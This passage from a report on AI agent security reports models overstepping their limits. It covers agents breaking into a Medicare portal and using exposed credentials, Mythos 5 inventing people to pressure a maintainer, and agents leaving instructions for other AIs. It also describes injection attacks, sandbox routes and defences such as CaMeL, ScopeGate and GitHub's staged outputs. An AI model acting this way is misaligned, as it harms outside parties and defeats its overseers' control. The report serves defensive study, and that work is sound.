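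In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

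The agents never left their sandbox, and they used a connection that AISI had given them, so this is mainly a case of excess permission. AISI intended the agents to attack only its simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed those networks and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The network controls did not enforce the intended limit either.

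Some of the actions were attempts to find a deputy. The invented people were meant to get the maintainer to approve changes that Mythos 5 had no right to approve itself. Mythos 5 also left instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and follow them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, which is a case of exposed credentials.

### OpenAI's cases outside security tests

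On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had earlier failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to the email, the model submitted instructions through the portal's public interface, which required no login, and the server followed them. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

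The server used its own permissions for a visitor who lacked them, so the outcome resembles a confused deputy problem. But a public statistics page presumably isn't meant to let visitors create files on the server, and both OpenAI and Services Australia treated the cause as a vulnerability. If fixing it leaves the portal's normal functions unchanged, the incident was an ordinary software exploit. It would be a confused deputy problem if the reporting service was designed to run visitors' instructions with access to those files.

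*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent obtained both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised, which is too little information to classify those cases.

OpenAI's agents also used a wiki as a message board. This was a case of excess permission, because nothing limited where the agents could post. Anyone could edit the wiki, so they needed neither a deputy nor a stolen password.

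### How the remedies differ

The table lists the main verdicts and a measure that would probably have prevented each failure.

| Case | Verdict | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and the container service | Borrowed authority | A check on who could send the service requests |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishing a package | Excess permission | No internet access |
| The security company's scanner | Borrowed authority, then stolen credentials | Keeping credentials away from the packages it runs |
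| Irregular's other exercises | Excess permission, then software flaws or exposed credentials | No internet access |
| AISI's challenge | Mainly excess permission | Internet access limited to the tools the agents needed |
| Medicare portal | Probably a plain software exploit | Correct code on the portal |
| The wiki | Excess permission | Limits on where agents could post |

A check at a privileged service would have done little in most of these cases, because the models didn't need such a service to reach their targets. The remedies may also require action by different organisations. In the scanner case, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the internet connection, but only the security company could have moved its credentials.

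Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, similarly distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats security controls, from authority failures, in which it misuses access it already has. Bhushan gives the July intrusion as an example of the first and AISI's case as an example of the second. The distinction is useful, but the o1-preview case does not fit it well. The model did not have to defeat a control, but the permission that mattered belonged to the container service, not to the model.

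AISI is now building finer network controls for its cybersecurity tests. These would reduce the agents' own permissions, but they could introduce a deputy if the agents get their tools through an intermediary with internet access they lack, instead of through an open connection. OpenAI's package service was such an intermediary before the July intrusion.

### What the public record leaves out

Companies largely decide which cases become public. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the July intrusion as a security incident, but saw the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment it had already described in its research. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it was prioritising its reviews by the type and severity of the effect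 on outsiders. That order is sensible for deciding whom to notify first but less useful for studying confused deputies, since a case as harmless as o1-preview's could come last.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more reports and a framework for disclosing such cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says the six cases included models misusing credentials. This could be a case of excess permission or stolen credentials, depending on whose credentials they were and how the models got them.

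Meta's case is also hard to classify from the outcome alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) lists Meta among the organisations that disclosed misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company. The classification depends on whether the model used a password, exploited a flaw or got another service to act for it.

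The number of disclosures is a poor guide to how often models do these things. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The timing of disclosures therefore depends partly on when companies search their records. Google was one of the last big developers to report a case, but its test took place in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

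The companies' cases are not independent either, because incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came from Irregular's testing environment. The results are hard to compare even where the total number of runs is known. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its 122 runs, while Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 per cent. AISI had given every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have obtained it. AISI's runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

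## Which designs keep a service from lending its authority?

Designers can keep a service from becoming a confused deputy by making it use the requester's rights instead of its own, taking away rights it doesn't need, stopping it from running a model's output as code, or having another program check each proposed action. Most real systems combine several of these measures.

### Using the requester's rights

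With a capability, the request itself carries the right to use a resource. Many services now do something similar with a signed token, a piece of data that specifies who a request is for and what it may cover. The service checks the signature and then uses only the rights in the token.

Baig and colleagues' hotel data service reads the user's hotels from such a token, which the company's login system has signed, and restricts every database query to those hotels. Unlike in the usual design, the agent's tools have no field for naming a hotel, so a misled agent has no way to request another customer's data.

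In the trials, 12 agents got around this design, all by tampering with the session file used in place of the token. Five wrote a new file and seven edited the existing one. The researchers' first detector checked only for unfamiliar files, so it missed the edited ones. They later sent requests with missing, expired or altered tokens to the company's real server, which rejected them all.

Telling the agent not to retrieve other hotels' data also worked. Claude asked for the data in all 18 trials without this instruction and in none of the 18 with it. The GPT-5.6 models also obeyed in all 15 of their trials. But 33 successes in 33 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent. A new model might also behave differently, whereas removing the field works regardless of the model.

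The live system is less strict than the design allows. It limits an agent to its user's hotels, but not necessarily to the one the user is working on. It also enforces this limit in application code, so anyone who got around that code could read every hotel's data. In the stronger version, the database would reject unauthorized queries.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a signed token protects by itself. In the pipeline, a supervisor passes on each task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries out approved tasks on a store of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

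In one experiment, a program that approved everything replaced the validator and held the secret key for signing approvals. When the executor made no checks of its own, it carried out every unsafe task. When it required a valid token for the specific task and consulted a separate policy on which actions were allowed, it carried out none, although the validator still approved them all. The policy alone also stopped every unsafe task, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign its own approvals.

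A signature therefore shows where an approval came from, but not whether the action is allowed. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, though the experiment did not test this. The perfect result also depends on a perfect policy. The first policy copied the labels that marked tasks as unsafe. The team then wrote a policy that didn't use the labels and worked equally well, but it had also written the tasks. The comparison of the two checks used only one run with one model.

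### Giving the service less to lend

A service cannot lend authority that it doesn't have. Hugging Face's converter would have been a less valuable target without the bot's token, and OpenAI's package service could not have given agents access to the internet if it had no connection itself.

OpenAI first repaired that service in early July 2026, removing the shared credential but leaving the internet connection. OpenAI reports that agents also got the rebuilt service to issue them anonymous tokens that lasted a year, though they failed to use these to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the service from the sandboxes later that month and then began a wider redesign.

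High-risk or untrusted code from models now has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* explains that an agent that takes over one of these operating systems doesn't automatically control the physical computer. Escape is still possible but considerably harder. This isolation alone would not have been enough in July, when the agents got out through the package service.

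The network changes are more relevant to confused deputies. OpenAI has one set of controls around each sandbox and another around the wider cluster of machines, and has added measures to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk jobs are not allowed internet access, either directly or through another service. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs can still reach.

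As an exception, high-risk jobs may use a service that provides cached internet content when a particular workflow needs it, and other research jobs can get permission to fetch live pages through it. Agents also misused the web cache that OpenAI had before July. In May, some used it with exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site, then sent a web search through the relay. A cache that fetches live pages, unlike one that returns only stored copies, can contact an address an agent chooses, so it needs the check on destinations that the package service lacked.

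### Accepting output only as data

File formats that can't contain code and parsers that never evaluate text prevent a model's output from running as a program. But a service also has to define exactly which data it accepts, and small mistakes in that definition can defeat a check.

Mellafe Zuvic found a flaw in an early version of ScopeGate, which checks agents' tool calls. The program compared each payment with a maximum, but let through the special value NaN ("not a number") because the computer does not count it as greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite number within a stated range. Baig and colleagues had a similar problem with hotel numbers. Their code accepted digits from any writing system, so two permissions that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel. Both fixes specified what is valid instead of what to reject.

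Some component has to compare each request with a rule about what the requester may do, because even a perfectly parsed request may not be allowed.

### Separating proposals from actions

A *staged output* is an action that a model proposes as data and a separate component checks before carrying it out. The check is essential even when the components are separate. OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex used one job to run the model and another to change issues, but the second job applied whatever labels the first returned.

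GitHub's Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents on build machines, puts checks between the two. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the rules in detail. Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to read each new bug report and post a comment asking for any missing information. The comment goes through these stages:

1. The maintainer writes a workflow that lets the agent propose comments. By default, the limit is one per run. GitHub turns this into a workflow with fixed permissions, and records a fingerprint of the settings so that it can detect later changes.
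2. The agent starts in a container with permission to read from GitHub but not to write. Separate containers hold the credentials for GitHub and for the AI model, so the agent can use both services without seeing the credentials. A firewall limits its other connections.
3. The agent reads the bug report and calls a tool to propose a comment. The server behind this tool checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file. It has no access to GitHub's programming interface, so it can't post the comment. The agent receives an identifier, which confirms only that the server recorded the request.
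4. After the agent exits, GitHub's storage passes the file to a separate job. The two jobs share no memory or credentials.
5. The second job checks that the workflow allows comments and that the agent has not exceeded the limit. It removes forbidden links and text that looks like a credential. It also determines where the comment will go. By default, this is the bug report that started the workflow, even if the agent gave a different number.
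6. The second job, which should hold only the write permissions it needs, posts the comment with a footer that identifies the workflow and the run. If the proposal fails a check, the job rejects it.

The rule about where the comment goes directly addresses the confused deputy problem. Hardy's customer could choose which file the compiler wrote to, but this agent can't choose which issue to comment on unless the maintainer explicitly allows it. Keeping credentials away from the agent also blocks the attack that Aikido demonstrated on Gemini.

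A separate job does not mean that a person reviews the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documentation warns that workflows can publish content or merge code changes automatically, depending on their settings. Maintainers can also write their own jobs to process an agent's output, and a careless script in one of these could repeat the mistake made in the Codex workflow.

### Checking values and combinations

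GitHub's rules mainly limit the type, number and destination of an agent's actions. Other services need to check particular values. ScopeGate does this by comparing each tool call with a policy written by the service's operator. It checks that the tool is listed, that values such as account numbers are approved, and that any payment is within the limit. For some actions, it also requires a key that helps prevent the same action from running twice. It refuses any call the policy doesn't allow.

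ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain's default code had carried out in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around its rules. An AI attacker that saw the reason for each refusal then made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and all of them failed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests of Mellafe Zuvic's own system, so they show that the approach can work, but not how hard ScopeGate is to defeat.

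The policy must never come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, whatever misleads the agent could also add the attacker's account to the approved list. A policy check seems particularly useful for cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in about 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for the leading models.

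ScopeGate checks each call separately, so it could miss harm from a combination of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email could email those files to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that remembers what an agent has done in a session and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. It also compares actions with the stated task and prevents an agent from delegating more authority than it has. Muruaga tested the system on several collections of attacks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The InjecAgent test checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool call. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on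 whether a model could be fooled.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Causing harm directly (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The attack success rates of zero depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one rule, 39.9 per cent of the attempted data thefts on InjecAgent succeeded. An attacker can also read a file in one session and send it in another, because the system does not track actions across sessions.

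Most of the direct attacks that still worked used a single action the agent was allowed to take. Muruaga's system doesn't examine the details of that action, such as who receives a payment. ScopeGate does, so the two checks complement each other.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach tracks which data a model or service can trust. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by dividing an agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes could distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

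*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL also protects the data. The software that runs the program labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it compares these labels with a policy, so it could refuse to send private notes to someone who isn't allowed to read them, even if the plan included sending a message.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger drop in completed tasks when several agents worked together. They gave five models 112 multi-step professional tasks, with and without CaMeL in each agent. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason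 is that the first model must plan every step before it sees any data. Adding policies on the data, which the researchers did not test, could lower the completion rate further.

They also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. In one test, a database agent retrieved information about job applicants, including a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarized this in a message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' information to the attacker. This is the weakness that MITRE's definition of a confused deputy describes, because the message no longer showed where its contents came from.

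Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. This version, called multi-CaMeL, completed an average of 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attack cases per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
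|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In this test, few attacks succeeded against the strongest models even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attacks adapted to a particular model may succeed more often than a fixed set. CaMeL has the advantage of protecting the plan whether or not the model notices an attack.

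### What the checks cannot decide

GitHub's specification acknowledges that an agent may stay within its limits and still write something plausible but inappropriate. The comment on the bug report could contain wrong advice and pass every check. It could also mislead another agent that reads the issue later, particularly if that agent trusts comments from the project's own automation.

The checker is also a service that reads AI output, and it often holds the permission that the designers took away from the agent. In GitHub's design, a bug in the code that cleans up comments would be in a job that can write to the project. This should be less risky than running an agent in that job, because the checker performs a few fixed operations that people can test thoroughly. But the faults in the early ScopeGate and in the code that read hotel numbers show that such programs need that testing.

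A model used as the checker can itself confuse instructions with data, which brings back the confused deputy problem. Safin and colleagues' second attack put a false claim of approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator, now a real model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the claim made it so strict that it also rejected 49.1 per cent of the legitimate ones. Adding another model call to remove such claims before they reached the validator reduced the false rejections to 7.4 per cent. The validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's policy check, which is an ordinary program, stopped them all.

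Graders have a further difficulty, because they can't give up the authority to score. The same designs can still remove everything else that a submission might exploit:

- The submitted code can run in an environment with no credentials or hidden answers.
- A grader outside that environment can check the code's outputs itself, instead of accepting the code's report of which tests passed.
- The program that records scores can take the run's identity from the testing system, as Baig and colleagues' service takes the hotel from a token. It can also accept only a number in the permitted range.

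These measures would stop a submission from changing another run's score or reporting its own test results, but the score still has to depend on the submission. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a similar limit in CaMeL, where untrusted data can't add a step to a plan but can determine which existing branch the program takes. For a grader, the branches are "pass" and "fail". An operator usually can't list every submission that deserves to pass, the way they can list the accounts that may receive a payment.

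A reward pipeline also needs its authority to change the model, and it handles too many outputs for people to review each one. DeepSeek's training run, for example, involved about 5.3 million graded answers. Developers can isolate the pipeline and check samples of its rewards, but most updates will depend on the grader being right.

### Cost and lost function

These protections interfere least with legitimate work when a service has a narrow job. A converter needs to read one file and write another, so taking away its network connection and other credentials should affect few legitimate conversions. An agent with an open-ended task is harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance everything it will need.

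Muruaga measured this loss on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. With those approvals, travel tasks were essentially unaffected, while completion of tasks in the messaging service Slack fell by 13.0 points. A real deployment would need someone to give the approvals, and people who receive too many requests may stop reading them carefully.

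GitHub describes a similar trade-off for coding agents, which need compilers and other tools from the machine they run on. It gives the agent a read-only view of most of the machine's files and hides the sensitive ones. This avoids reinstalling everything inside the container, but GitHub must identify every sensitive location correctly.

Some of the delay comes from older systems rather than the protection itself. In Baig and colleagues' live service, the restriction added 387 milliseconds to a typical query, but a missing database index caused 346 of those. One way of writing the restriction made queries 57 times slower. Another largely avoided this slowdown where the right index existed, but it required database changes that the live system did not have.

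OpenAI's changes took a lot of time and work for a different reason, because the company had to rebuild systems it was already using. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the work took "substantial engineering". On 18 August, smaller training runs were continuing, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold.
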